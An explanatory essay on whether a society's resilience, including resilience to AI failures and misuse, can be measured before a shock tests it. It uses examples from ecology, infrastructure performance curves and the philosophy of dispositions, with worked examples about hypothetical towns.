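# Can a society's resilience be measured before a shock tests it, and can AI's effect on it?

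## What resilience is and why calm periods can hide its loss

Resilience is a system's capacity to keep working during a severe shock, or to start working again afterward. Engineers, psychologists, ecologists and disaster planners all use the word, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. According to *Resilience*, Thorén's (2021) handbook chapter on the concept's history, materials scientists were using the word by the late nineteenth century and psychologists by the 1980s, while sustainability researchers took their version from the ecology of the early 1970s. People who work on AI policy now use it too. They want to know how well a society would hold up if AI systems failed, if somebody misused them, or if institutions had come to depend on them too heavily.

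Resilience is hard to measure because a society can lose it without any change in everyday services. Suppose two towns of the same size, Aston and Burley, have hospitals that treat the same number of patients with the same waiting times for ten years, and waterworks that never miss a day. Aston's hospital employs more nurses than an ordinary week needs. Twice a year its staff run the wards on paper charts, and the waterworks crew practises opening the valves by hand. Burley cut its spare posts and dropped the drills at the start of the decade. Anyone comparing their service records would rank the towns equal, or put Burley ahead because it gets the same results for less money. Then a storm knocks out power and communications for a week, and only Aston copes.

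The cuts had made Burley fragile before the storm hit, but ten years of waiting times showed no sign of it. Someone could have seen it in the staffing rota, but only if they had thought to read it and had guessed correctly that a storm would require spare nurses and paper charts.

A shock is a disturbance large enough to threaten a system's essential functions, as the storm was. A calm period is a stretch without shocks, though small disturbances such as a bad flu week or a burst pipe still occur.

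### Resilience of what, to what?

A claim that Aston is resilient needs to specify the shock. Aston can get through a week without power, but it might do badly in an epidemic in which the spare nurses fall ill along with everyone else. In *From Metaphor to Measurement* (2001), Carpenter, Walker and colleagues argued that assessing a system's resilience requires first answering "resilience of what to what?", by specifying which configuration of the system and which disturbances are meant.

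They also wanted the time scale stated. Iron axes probably helped early farming societies to persist, because people with axes could clear more forest and grow more food. Over a longer span, people cleared so much forest that fallow periods could no longer restore the soil, and the axes had made the society less resilient. Resilience also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A region in drought can survive on supplies from the rest of the country, but if many regions need rescuing at once, the resilience of the whole country is in doubt. Burley might have got through its storm with nurses borrowed from the next town, but only if the storm had not hit that town too.

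In *Is resilience a normative concept?*, Thorén and Olsson (2017) propose a schema in which a system S is resilient if it absorbs a disturbance D while maintaining some property I. In their example, D is the squeeze of two fingers on an egg or a tennis ball, and I is an unbroken outer shell. The tennis ball's shell stays intact under much greater pressure than the egg's because it can change shape.

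People agree about what must persist (I) in an egg, but they disagree about it in a society. Thorén and Olsson imagine a community that migrates after a series of severe storms. If living in that place is essential to being that community, it has collapsed; otherwise it has adapted, and the move is a sign of resilience. The physical facts are the same either way. Thorén and Olsson still count resilience as a descriptive concept, but somebody has to decide what must persist before anyone can describe a system's resilience, and for social systems that decision usually involves values.

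The same choice arises with AI. Suppose a hospital hands its diagnoses to an AI system and its doctors slowly lose the skill. The hospital may have lost no resilience if the function to preserve is "patients get a correct diagnosis" and the range of shocks excludes a long failure of the AI system. It has lost a good deal if the function is "doctors can diagnose". Resilience is also not always desirable. Carpenter and colleagues point out that dictatorships and polluted water supplies can be highly resilient.

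A usable definition of resilience is therefore the capacity of a specified system to keep or regain specified functions under a specified range of shocks. A resilience score published without those three details does not measure anything in particular.

### Bouncing back and holding on

The words "keep or regain" combine two ideas that ecologists have distinguished. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) used *stability* for a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system was more stable if it returned faster and fluctuated less. The paper used *resilience* for a system's ability to absorb change and still persist. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) later called speed of return "engineering resilience" and the capacity to absorb disturbance "ecological resilience". Many arguments about resilience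 are between people who use the word in these two different senses.

A system can have either stability or resilience without the other. When Holling wrote, the spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canada's forests, had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was exceedingly rare between outbreaks. Each outbreak destroyed the mature balsam fir, which kept the fir from crowding out the spruce and birch, so the whole community of trees, insects and predators survived. Holling judged that community highly unstable and, because of its instability, enormously resilient. In the Great Lakes, by contrast, fishing fleets took large harvests of sturgeon, herring and whitefish for a prolonged period, but those harvests were not evidence of a safe margin. The populations then dropped suddenly and showed no sign of recovering after the fishing eased.

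Holling warned from cases like these that managers who aim for a steady maximum yield may wear down resilience until a rare event that the system would once have absorbed sets off a sudden change. Thorén's handbook chapter explains this with a ball resting in a cup. Disturbances push the ball around, but human intervention can also make the cup shallower, until a minor push sends the ball over the rim. A ball at rest can sit in the same spot whether the cup is deep or shallow. In practice, according to the US Geological Survey's summary *Ecological resilience* (2016), it is often clear that a system has exceeded its resilience but difficult to predict when it will.

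In *Resilience as a Unifying Concept*, Thorén (2014) finds much the same division across materials science, psychology, ecology and sustainability science. A *local* concept of resilience concerns returning to some reference state after a disturbance, and a *global* one concerns maintaining some property during it. A hospital that closes for two days and then reopens at full strength does well on the local concept but badly on the global one. A hospital that stays open but needs a year to get its waiting times back to normal does the reverse. Recovery probably matters more for a tax office, whereas an intensive care unit needs to keep running because patients could die during even a short closure. A definition that accepts either, such as "keep or regain", is convenient, but anyone measuring resilience should report the two separately. Thorén also cautions that fields can share an abstract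 concept without sharing a method, and that studying what makes particular systems resilient will take a range of techniques.

### What an observer can see, and when

The word "resilience" also causes confusion because people apply it to different links in a causal chain. Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024), in *Do we practice what we preach?*, describe this chain for infrastructure such as power grids. A system has properties, which together give it capacities. When a disruption comes, the system responds using some of those capacities, and this process, together with the disruption, produces an outcome. Some of these links can be observed earlier than others.

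| Link in the chain | In Aston | When an observer can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Properties: how the system is set up | Spare nurses, paper charts, a calendar of drills | At any time |
| Capacities: what the system is able to do | The ability to run the wards without power | Never directly, only by inference |
| Processes: what the system does in response | Staff switching to paper during the storm | Only once a disruption has begun |
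| Outcome: how well the functions held up | Patients treated that week | In part during the disruption, in full afterwards |

Halekotte and colleagues argue that resilience is best understood as a capacity, which is how the large majority of the 302 engineering definitions they looked at describe it. They reason that if resilience were a process or an outcome, it would not exist between disruptions. Burley would then have lost no resilience until the storm arrived, which seems wrong, and a town council would have nothing to maintain in the meantime. The difficulty with treating resilience as a capacity is that capacities are the only link in the chain that nobody can observe directly.

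Resilience and day-to-day performance can therefore change independently. When the wind drops, a wind farm's output falls but its resilience doesn't change. When a storm destroys a redundant power line, the grid becomes less able to absorb the next failure, but no customer notices because the line was a spare. Halekotte and colleagues say that the literature has largely neglected events of this kind, and that operators who watch only performance might miss the increased danger before a second disruption follows. An engineer who walks the route will still find the fallen line.

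Carpenter and colleagues studied a slower case, the clear lakes of North American farm country. Phosphorus from fertiliser and manure builds up in the soil, and rain and snowmelt carry some of it into the water. While phosphorus in the water is low, oxygen stays plentiful and phosphorus in the lake bed stays bound to iron. If a large pulse of phosphorus washes in, algae flourish, then sink and rot, which uses up the oxygen near the bottom. The iron compounds then release their phosphorus, which feeds more algae. So over a range of conditions, either a clear or a turbid state can sustain itself. In their model, the resilience of the clear state is the size of the pulse needed to tip the lake into the turbid one.

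As phosphorus accumulates in the soil and the lake bed, the lake's capacity to absorb pulses of phosphorus shrinks, eventually to zero. More phosphorus in the soil also makes large pulses more likely. In the model, water quality declines somewhat before the lake tips, but the decline is a poor guide to how close the tipping point is. Soil phosphorus is a better guide, and farm agencies often measure it routinely. Ecologists can use it in calm periods as a proxy for resilience because they understand how phosphorus tips a lake. Nobody has an equally good account of what tips a society.

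### Four functions, one of them different in kind

The fullest official statement on resilience to AI is in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than a hundred experts helped produce. The report defines societal resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and it groups protective measures by these four functions. For AI-enabled cyberattacks, multi-factor authentication helps a society resist. Dividing a network into segments helps it absorb an attack, because infected parts can be cut off while backups keep critical operations running. Offline backups help it recover, and incident reporting that informs better defences helps it adapt.

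"Resist" differs from the other terms because Bengio and colleagues use it for measures that reduce the likelihood of a shock as well as its severity. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), which adapts a set of national indicators to companies that deploy AI agents, distinguishes making a harm less likely from raising a society's capacity to absorb it. Halekotte and colleagues note that researchers increasingly dispute whether resilience should include prevention.

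The narrower usage is safer for measurement. A country with excellent cyber defences may go a decade without a serious attack and let its manual procedures lapse because it never needs them. An index that added prevention to absorption could rise throughout that decade even as the country became less able to cope with an attack that got through.

Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested", but they treat AI as only partly a threat to resilience. AI systems also find software flaws before attackers do and improve disaster forecasting. Whether AI strengthens or weakens resilience overall is an empirical question.

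### The claim about AI

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes by which AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. On the familiar "decisive" route, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions build up, "collectively and gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

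Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated media have ruined public debate, surveillance has spread, and household devices have become easy targets for criminals. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash in the blackout. Long-standing distrust turns into unrest and hinders repairs. Governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

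Much of this would be visible as it happened. Statisticians can count lost jobs and security breaches, and pollsters can ask about trust. But a loss of resilience would not have shown itself yet. Saying in 2039 that this society has lost resilience means that it would cope worse with a continental blackout than it would have done before, even though no blackout has happened. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. Counting harms is not enough to measure it, because two societies could suffer the same number of breaches and only one of them learn from each.

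Even the collapse would be ambiguous evidence of lost resilience. Kasirzadeh writes that in a sufficiently fragile world a modest perturbation could start the cascade, and if a modest shock brought down a society that had withstood similar ones before, lost resilience would be the natural explanation. But the trigger in the 2040 scenario is a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, which would do terrible damage even to a society in excellent condition. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing the harm a given shock would do to a society that has adopted AI with the harm it would do to the same society without AI. The difference is the AI-attributable resilience loss, which cannot be observed directly because the society without AI does not exist.

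Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that nobody could track such a build-up in practice by arguing that its complexity is a reason for better monitoring. Oversight bodies for each sector would share data, follow critical thresholds and look for early warning signals, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. Kasirzadeh grants that such monitoring needs significant development and that how to identify early warning signals is an open question. The proposal depends on finding these signals, because without them regulators would learn that a society had lost resilience only after a trigger had made it fail.

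## The argument that resilience cannot be observed without a shock

Some researchers think that waiting for a failure is the only way to find out whether a system was resilient. Their reasoning turns on the kind of property resilience is, and in its simplest form it runs like this:

1. Resilience is a disposition: it concerns what a system would do under certain conditions.
2. A disposition manifests only under its stimulus, the condition that triggers it. Sugar manifests its solubility by dissolving, and it dissolves only once it is in a liquid.
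3. The stimulus for resilience is a shock, and calm periods contain no shocks.
4. Nobody can observe a disposition while it is not manifesting.
5. So nobody can measure resilience in a calm period.

The first three steps are hard to deny outright, though each needs some qualification. Most of the problems are in step 4 and in the shift from "observe" to "measure" between steps 4 and 5.

### Who holds a strong version

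In *Why Can Organizational Resilience Not Be Measured?*, Sevilla, Ruiz-Martín and colleagues (2023) reviewed 41 papers on organisational resilience and 18 on "dynamic capabilities", a business-school term for a firm's ability to rebuild its skills and routines as its surroundings change. They argue that resilience is a dynamic capability, that a company or other organisation either has it or does not, and that only a disruption can show which.

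They give three reasons. First, all the metrics they found, such as recovery time and total losses, require a disruption to calculate. Second, leading writers on dynamic capabilities treat these capabilities as something a firm either has or lacks. Third, a firm may fail at any stage of its response, which nobody can know in advance.

These arguments do not show that resilience cannot be observed without a shock. A lack of methods up to 2023 does not prove that no method is possible, and the review itself describes questionnaires that staff can fill in before any shock. Whether the scores predict anything is an empirical question. According to the passage that Sevilla and colleagues quote on dynamic capabilities, a firm either has a certain practice, process or routine or does not have it, and an auditor could often check this without a shock. The risk of failing partway through rules out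 a guarantee, but a measure can be useful without one, as weather forecasts are.

Psychologists have a more radical version of this argument. *How can we measure resilience?*, from the research network intresa, defines resilience as an outcome, namely how a person's mental health after adversity compares with their mental health before it. On this definition, no questionnaire, gene test or brain scan taken before the adversity can measure resilience, and "staying healthy in the absence of stressors is not resilience". Researchers must also measure how much adversity each person faced, because the same impairment shows less resilience after a weaker stressor.

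Intresa reaches the same conclusion as Sevilla and colleagues but contradicts their reasoning. Sevilla and colleagues treat resilience as a capability that a firm has or lacks before the disruption. Intresa defines it as an outcome, which makes step 5 true because it rejects step 1.

That choice is reasonable for a study of people who have already been through something terrible. Its drawback for a town council, as Halekotte and colleagues identified, is that resilience would not exist between disruptions. Researchers who reserve "resilience" for the outcome need another word for a town's condition beforehand, and they then have to ask whether anyone can measure that condition.

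### Carnap's match

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty in *Testability and Meaning* (1936), where he asked how a scientific language could introduce words like "soluble" and "fragile". He showed that if "soluble in water" means "dissolves whenever someone puts it in water", then anything that is never put in water counts as soluble, because in the logic he was using, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. His example was a wooden match that had never been in water and, because he had burnt it completely the day before, never would be. By the same reasoning, a town that never has a storm would count as certain to survive one and also as certain to collapse in one.

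Carnap's replacement was a rule he called a reduction sentence: if a thing is put into water at some time, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves at that time. The rule classifies anything that somebody has put in water. Nobody put the burnt match in water, so the rule does not imply either that it was soluble or that it was not.

Applied to towns, the rule would be that if a storm hits, the town is resilient if and only if its wards stay open. Burley would then have been neither resilient nor fragile for ten years. This goes further than step 4, since there would be no fact about the town's resilience for an observer to miss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), many philosophers found it deeply problematic that Carnap's rule left untested things undecided.

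As a partial remedy, Carnap suggested adding the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have been in water and have not dissolved, so the match was insoluble. This leaves undecided only things made of a substance that nobody has ever put in water, and further laws could gradually narrow that group. Scientists discover such laws by testing, then decide to rely on them in cases they have not tested. Anyone who estimates a town's resilience in a calm period makes the same kind of decision, which can be good or bad.

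### What would happen if a shock came

Later philosophers replaced this "if" with a counterfactual one. The simple conditional analysis says that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it *would* respond that way if it underwent the stimulus. This also covers things that are never tested. The match is not soluble, because it would not have dissolved in water. Burley was fragile all along, because its wards would have closed if a storm had come.

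A disposition such as resilience can't be defined as what a thing would do under the stimulus, although that is a natural reading. Philosophers have found three kinds of case in which a thing's disposition doesn't match what it would do under the stimulus, and all three have plausible social versions.

**Masks.** A glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck, but it is still fragile. The packing leaves the glass unchanged and blocks the process by which the blow would break it. Suppose that army helicopters arrive in Burley on the first night of the storm and carry every patient to a hospital elsewhere, so nobody goes untreated. Burley's staffing rota is as thin as before, but an assessor who counted treated patients would give the town the same mark as Aston. The error would become apparent when a wider storm kept the helicopters busy elsewhere.

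**Reverse finks.** C. B. Martin imagined a device attached to a live wire that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but nobody who touches it gets a shock. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) called a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it. He pointed out that the device could simply be a fast circuit breaker, which doesn't have to act instantly as long as it interrupts the process before the harm is done.

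People can act as circuit breakers too. Suppose forty retired nurses walk to Burley's hospital as the storm approaches, and by evening they have ended the shortage that made it fragile. Unlike the helicopters, which left the weakness in place and prevented its effects, the nurses remove the weakness.

Anyone who doubts that Burley was ever fragile can consider an example from Lewis. A sorcerer watches over one glass, identical to the others from its production line, and resolves to toughen it by magic if anyone strikes it. The unprotected glasses are fragile, and the sorcerer's glass is exactly like them, so it must be fragile too. It would survive a blow only because of the sorcerer's spell.

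The retired nurses are a harder case because they live in Burley. If the system under assessment is the hospital, they are outsiders and the hospital is fragile. But their readiness to help is a feature of the town, so if the town is being assessed, it was more resilient than the rota suggested. Philosophers disagree about a similar case, a glass with a built-in mechanism that would toughen it on impact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi denies that the glass is fragile, and several others have criticised his view. An assessor doesn't have to settle this disagreement, but does have to say what the system includes.

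**Mimics.** A styrofoam plate isn't fragile, but in one of Lewis's examples it would break if struck, only because a man who hates styrofoam is close enough to recognise the sound and would tear the plate apart. Similarly, suppose a bank whose assets comfortably exceed its debts announces a modest loss on its loans. A rumour spreads, the depositors all ask for their money on the same morning, and the bank has to sell its loans for whatever it can get and fails. Anyone who knew only about the loss and the failure would wrongly infer that the bank had too little capital to bear the loss.

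The bank was fragile to runs but not to loan losses of that size. A regulator might object that any bank a run can ruin is simply fragile. The distinction still matters in practice, because emergency lending can stop a run on a solvent bank but cannot restore lost capital.

Choi and another philosopher, Gundersen, defend the simple analysis by describing the stimulus more fully. They say that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, not when struck. This implies that wrapping a glass changes its dispositions, which Lewis's argument from identical glasses counts against. The idea is still very useful for keeping records, because an assessor can report separately whether Burley can get through a week-long storm with army help and whether it can do so alone.

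Gebharter and Fischer (2019), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, include this dependence on circumstances in their analysis. They treat a disposition as a cause-and-effect structure in which bringing about the stimulus raises the probability of the manifestation in certain circumstances. The same disposition can therefore support different predictions in different settings. Because their account allows for chance, it can also describe a town that would keep its wards open in most storms of a given size but not all.

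### What a thing is like before the test

Lewis's own repair starts from a thing's condition before the stimulus. When a fragile glass breaks, the blow and some property of the glass together cause it to break. Lewis called that property a *causal basis* of the fragility. On his reformed analysis, slightly simplified, a thing is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if it has some intrinsic property *B* such that, if it underwent *s* and kept *B* for long enough, *s* and *B* would jointly cause *r*.

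In Burley's hospital, *B* is the thin staff rota and the lapsed drills. If a storm struck and neither changed, the wards would close. The hospital is therefore fragile whether or not the retired nurses turn up, just as the wire is live whether or not a circuit breaker is fitted.

The repair handles finks but not masks. A wrapped glass keeps its internal structure when someone hits it, yet it doesn't break. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, thinks a further change to the wording can fix this. Busck Gundersen (2017) examined a range of defences and concluded that none of them saves Lewis's analysis. That is a problem for anyone trying to define "disposition", but it matters less for measurement, because an inspector can look for the causal basis of a town's fragility whether or not something is masking it.

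The idea of a causal basis makes step 4 of the argument look weak. A fragile glass may not break for years, but whatever would make it break is in the glass now. Philosophers disagree about whether every disposition has a causal basis of this kind. *In defence of causal bases* (2008) argues that every disposition does, whereas Martin held that dispositionality is an irreducible side of every property. The hard cases are properties like an electron's charge, which may have no deeper structure. A hospital does have such structure, and any disposition it has presumably depends on its staff, equipment and routines.

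However, causal bases can be hard to find. Lewis noted that they may differ from one fragile thing to another. One town may be fragile because it lacks nurses, and another because its pumps and telephones depend on the same power line. An inspector who has learned to look for the first weakness may miss the second.

He also described a glass that, when struck, loses one basis for fragility and immediately gains another. It breaks, but not because of the fragility it had before. Suppose Burley responds to the storm by bringing in agency nurses, which ends the shortage, but the wards then fail because the nurses don't know where anything is. The failure would not prove that the council's old staffing level was too low, because the storm did not test that level.

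### More than one kind of shock, and more than one size

The analyses so far pair each disposition with one conditional, but Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, argues that hardly any ordinary disposition fits a single conditional. A fragile glass may break when someone hits it with a spoon, drops it or presses on it for a long time, or when a soprano sings at it. A philosopher who wants a single conditional has two options. The first is to choose one stimulus, such as a hammer blow. All fragile things may well break when hit with a hammer, but a glass that shatters on the floor would then not count as manifesting its fragility. The second is to group all the triggers together and say that a fragile thing would break if it were "stressed". This is false of many fragile things. Moving a vase into a warmer room is a kind of stress, since a change of temperature can split an old wooden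 chair, but the vase will not break.

"Aston would cope if it were shocked" has the same defect. If "shocked" means "hit by a storm", the sentence leaves out epidemics and cyberattacks. If it means "hit by any shock", the sentence is probably false of every town. This is the logical reason to ask, as Carpenter and colleagues do, "resilience of what to what?"

Vetter makes a similar point about size. A glass can be struck with a force of 1, 8 or 142 newtons, and it may survive the first two but not the third. Since force varies continuously, even the disposition to break when struck involves infinitely many conditionals. Friend (2023), in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, replaces the list of conditionals with an equation that gives the response as a function of the stimulus. Such an equation could describe how a buoyant object rises faster in a denser liquid. For a town,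 the equivalent would be a curve showing the share of patients treated at each level of storm severity. Two towns' curves can cross, so that one town treats a larger share of patients in moderate storms and the other does so in extreme ones.

Friend's equation also covers the case without a stimulus, because we need to know what difference the stimulus makes. A lump of iron on a fishing line will rise through water if someone reels it in, but it would have risen without the water too, so its rising is no sign of buoyancy. Likewise, if Burley's waiting times fall in the year after the storm because a new clinic was due to open anyway, the improvement is no sign of resilience.

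### How resilience comes in degrees

A conditional is either true or false, so it cannot express that Aston is *more* resilient than Burley. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a solution in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). They consider all the cases in which the stimulus occurs, each specified in every detail causally relevant to the outcome. A thing has the disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of those cases, and it is more disposed than another thing if it would give the response in a larger proportion.

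Applied to resilience, this produces something close to a score. Let *k* be 1 for each case in which the town keeps its wards open and 0 for each case in which it doesn't, and give each case a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

*R* = *w*₁*k*₁ + *w*₂*k*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*k*ₙ

An assessor who cares about partial failure can let *k* take values in between.

The score is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on the choice of cases and weights. Suppose a third town, Denby, has spread its medical staff over a dozen small clinics. Infections pass less easily between the clinics, but a storm that blocks the roads cuts them off from one another. Suppose also that an assessor somehow knew how Aston and Denby would do in ten storms and ten epidemics.

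| | Storms with wards open | Epidemics with wards open | Score with equal weight on storms and epidemics | Score with three-quarters of the weight on epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aston | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.65 | 0.525 |
| Denby | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.675 |

Aston ranks higher if storms carry more than 40% of the weight, and Denby if they carry less. Neither town changes between the last two columns. The range of cases also affects the results, since adding a few hundred light showers to the list of storms would push both towns' storm results towards 100%.

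Weighting each shock by its likelihood would make the score a useful estimate of the town's chance of coping with the next shock. But the score would also change whenever the climate or attackers' behaviour changed, even if the town stayed the same. Testing whether the society itself has become less resilient therefore requires keeping the shocks and their weights fixed.

Philosophers have raised a more technical objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as serious. There are infinitely many possible cases, and by the way mathematicians compare infinite sets, the set in which Aston copes may well be the same size as the set in which Denby copes. Saying that one copes in a larger proportion of cases then has no clear meaning without a non-arbitrary way to compare the sets. Vetter adds in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that the cases must be maximally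 specific, so a short list of rough scenarios would not avoid the problem.

This problem may be fatal to the theory of dispositions, but an assessor can still produce a score by choosing a finite set of scenarios, publishing the weights and accepting that the score is relative to both. If an index reports a country's resilience as 71 out of 100 without disclosing its scenarios and weights, the score still depends on them, but readers can't see how.

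### Testing the steps

These distinctions make the argument look much weaker. Step 1 holds if resilience means a capacity. Steps 2 and 3 hold for large shocks but not for every stimulus. Calm periods still include small shocks, such as burst pipes and bad flu weeks, and a town's response to them sits at the low end of the same curve as its response to a disaster. How well the first response predicts the second is a separate question, because a town that copes with small shocks may still fail under a large one.

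Step 4 is false unless "observe" means "observe directly". Everybody knows that a wine glass is fragile, even one that has sat untouched since it was bought, and they would be right even if it never broke. *Teleological Dispositions* points out that a vase disposed to break when struck may instead be destroyed by melting. People have two kinds of evidence that the wine glass is fragile. Other glasses like it have broken, and materials scientists understand why: glass hardly deforms before it fractures, so a small crack under stress can run right through it.

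The two kinds of knowledge support each other, but a prediction can rest mostly on one of them. A person who knew no physics could rely on the broken glasses, as Carnap relied on other pieces of wood. An engineer with a new type of glass could predict a good deal about its fragility from its structure before anyone had broken a sample.

Inferring resilience from indirect evidence can still count as measurement, because a great deal of measurement is inference. Nobody sees the strength of an electric current, for example. Carnap listed several ways to determine it: the heat it produces in a wire, the movement of a magnetic needle, and the amount of silver or hydrogen it separates out of a liquid. People discovered empirically that these methods agree, and the agreement is a good reason to trust them. Similarly, if staffing levels, drill results and recovery from minor faults all ranked a group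 of hospitals in the same order, that would be some reason to think they measured the same thing, though they could also share an error.

So the general argument fails. Dispositions are not unknowable merely because they are not manifesting, and resilience is no exception.

### Societies are not wine glasses

Even if the argument fails for dispositions in general, the sceptic has a stronger case when it is limited to societies. The glass is easy to judge because many glasses like it have broken and its material is well understood. There are few comparable cases of societies failing under a shock, and how a society works is less well understood.

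Societies are not made in identical batches, so researchers cannot test a few to learn how the rest would respond to a shock. Carnap could use his law about substances to classify the match because other pieces of wood had been in water, but he could not have used it for a substance that nobody had tested. A country that lost all its AI systems for a month, after its hospitals, banks and ministries had run on them for a decade, would be like an untested substance.

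The sceptic is right about whole societies but overstates the case about their parts. Hospitals are much alike and hundreds have lost power, so an engineer who knows how long a generator runs and how many nurses a dark ward needs can say something useful about the next hospital to lose power. But a society made of sound parts is not necessarily sound, since Aston and Burley might each be planning to borrow nurses from the other.

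The causal basis of resilience is also obscure. A 2015 article by Thorén and Johannes Persson distinguishes definitions that describe only a behaviour, such as continuing to function after a shock, from definitions that use the behaviour to refer to whatever mechanisms produce it. Their example is the Ottoman Empire, which lasted for centuries through many calamities. Calling it resilient in the first sense is uncontroversial, as is suggesting that its resilience had eroded before the First World War ended it. Calling it resilient *in the same way as an ecosystem* is more contentious, because that implies something about the inner structure of empires.

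Inferring resilience from its causes requires knowing how those causes produce it. Ecologists know this for the lakes that Carpenter and colleagues studied, but their knowledge does not carry over to a parliament or a payments system just because the same definition of resilience fits. A researcher who borrows a warning sign from ecology has to show that the social system has a mechanism that would produce that sign.

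The last difficulty is that societies change, sometimes because of the shock itself. Schlosser observes that when people call an ordinary object fragile, they assume its inner make-up will not suddenly change when it is struck. That assumption is safe for a glass, but societies change fairly routinely in a disaster, as people volunteer, governments suspend rules and firms switch their factories to other products. Changes during a shock can also make a society less resilient, for example if exhausted staff quit or neighbours start hoarding. An inventory of Burley's nurses taken in June may be out of date by the second day of an October storm.

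This is a serious objection to anyone who claims precision, and it should widen the error bars on every estimate made in a calm period. But it also applies to measurements made after a shock, so it doesn't justify waiting for one. After its storm, Burley will have new nurses, a rewritten plan and a shaken council. A measurement made then, by the methods that Sevilla and colleagues allow, describes how the old Burley coped with that storm. To predict how the new Burley will cope with the next one, an assessor has to reason from one system to a similar one, which the sceptic said could not be done.

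## What a shock reveals and what it leaves hidden

Waiting for a shock makes sense only if the shock shows how resilient the system was. The usual evidence is a performance curve, a plot of how well a system functions before, during and after a shock. Michel Bruneau and colleagues introduced it in 2003 in work on earthquakes. According to Halekotte and colleagues, it has become the most popular way to present the outcome of a disruption to infrastructure. Many researchers call it a "resilience curve", but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) advises against that name because the vertical axis usually shows performance, not resilience.

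### Adding up the loss

Let *Q*(*t*) be a system's performance at time *t*, as a percentage of its normal level. A shock hits at *t*₀, and the system is back to normal at *t*₁. Bruneau and colleagues measured the loss as the area between the curve and the 100% line:

*L* = ∫ [100 − *Q*(*t*)] d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₁

If time is in days, the loss is measured in percentage-point-days, so a hospital that runs at 90% for one day loses 10. In the simplest case, performance drops at once and then climbs back in a straight line, so the lost area is a triangle whose size is half the depth of the drop times the days to recover.

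Suppose a storm hits two hospital networks. The coastal network falls to 60% of its normal capacity and recovers linearly over 10 days, so it loses ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 percentage-point-days. The inland network falls only to 80% but takes 20 days to recover linearly, so it also loses ½ × 20 × 20 = 200 percentage-point-days.

| | Coastal network | Inland network |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest performance | 60% | 80% |
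| Days to full recovery | 10 | 20 |
| Loss in percentage-point-days | 200 | 200 |
| Recovery per day | 4 points | 1 point |
| Days below 70% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Days below 90% | 7.5 | 10 |

The networks score equally on the Bruneau measure, but the inland network absorbed the storm better and the coastal one recovered better. *RESMETRIC* (2025), which presents a tool for analysing such curves, warns that the area can miss this difference. The tool also measures how long a system spends below a threshold. If the networks need 70% of capacity to keep every intensive care bed open, only the coastal network fell short. If they need 90% to continue planned operations, both fell short, the inland network for longer. If a second storm had hit on day 10, the coastal network would already have recovered fully, but the inland one would still have been at 90%.

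*Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions to metro lines, sorts the measures engineers take from these curves into magnitude, duration, integral and rate. The table has at least one of each. Anyone who has drawn the curve should probably report all four, since doing so takes almost no extra work.

### One curve, one event

Even together, these figures describe only how each network responded to one storm. Halekotte and colleagues argue that a capacity covers many possible events, so measuring it takes many performance curves. They give the example of a town with dikes and a pumping system behind them. If the dikes hold during a flood, the pumps aren't needed, so the town's performance curve is the same whether or not they work. In a higher flood, working pumps would matter a great deal.

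Halekotte and colleagues criticise Bruneau and colleagues for measuring resilience with a single curve. In their 2003 paper, Bruneau and colleagues define resilience as an ability to mitigate hazards, contain the effects of disasters and recover from them. A single curve can measure that ability only if one response is typical of everything the system can do, an assumption the paper does not discuss. The criticism is fair, but Halekotte and colleagues accept that a single curve is enough for someone who wants to know only how well the system copes with one particular event.

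A curve also depends on what people decide to do. *Can we actually measure resilience?*, from the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, describes a study that found resilience depends on the type of response as well as on the system's condition when the shock hits. A hospital director who evacuates on the first night will produce a different curve from one who waits for the power to return, even with the same staff and generators.

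Researchers can collect many curves when shocks are frequent. Weather cuts off electricity somewhere every year, and *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) grouped 222 curves from real weather events by shape. Researchers can simulate rarer events. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) samples many ways infrastructure might fail during a given weather event and averages the loss of service. It also keeps the whole distribution of losses. This is useful because an average can hide a severe loss. A network that loses 200 percentage-point-days in each of ten scenarios has the same average as one that loses nothing in nine and 2,000 in the tenth.

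Simulated curves are only as good as the model behind them, and building that model requires knowing how the system works. Planned exercises can supply real curves, but only for shocks mild enough to inflict on purpose. There is no large collection of curves for countries that have lost their AI systems.

### Two earthquakes in Christchurch

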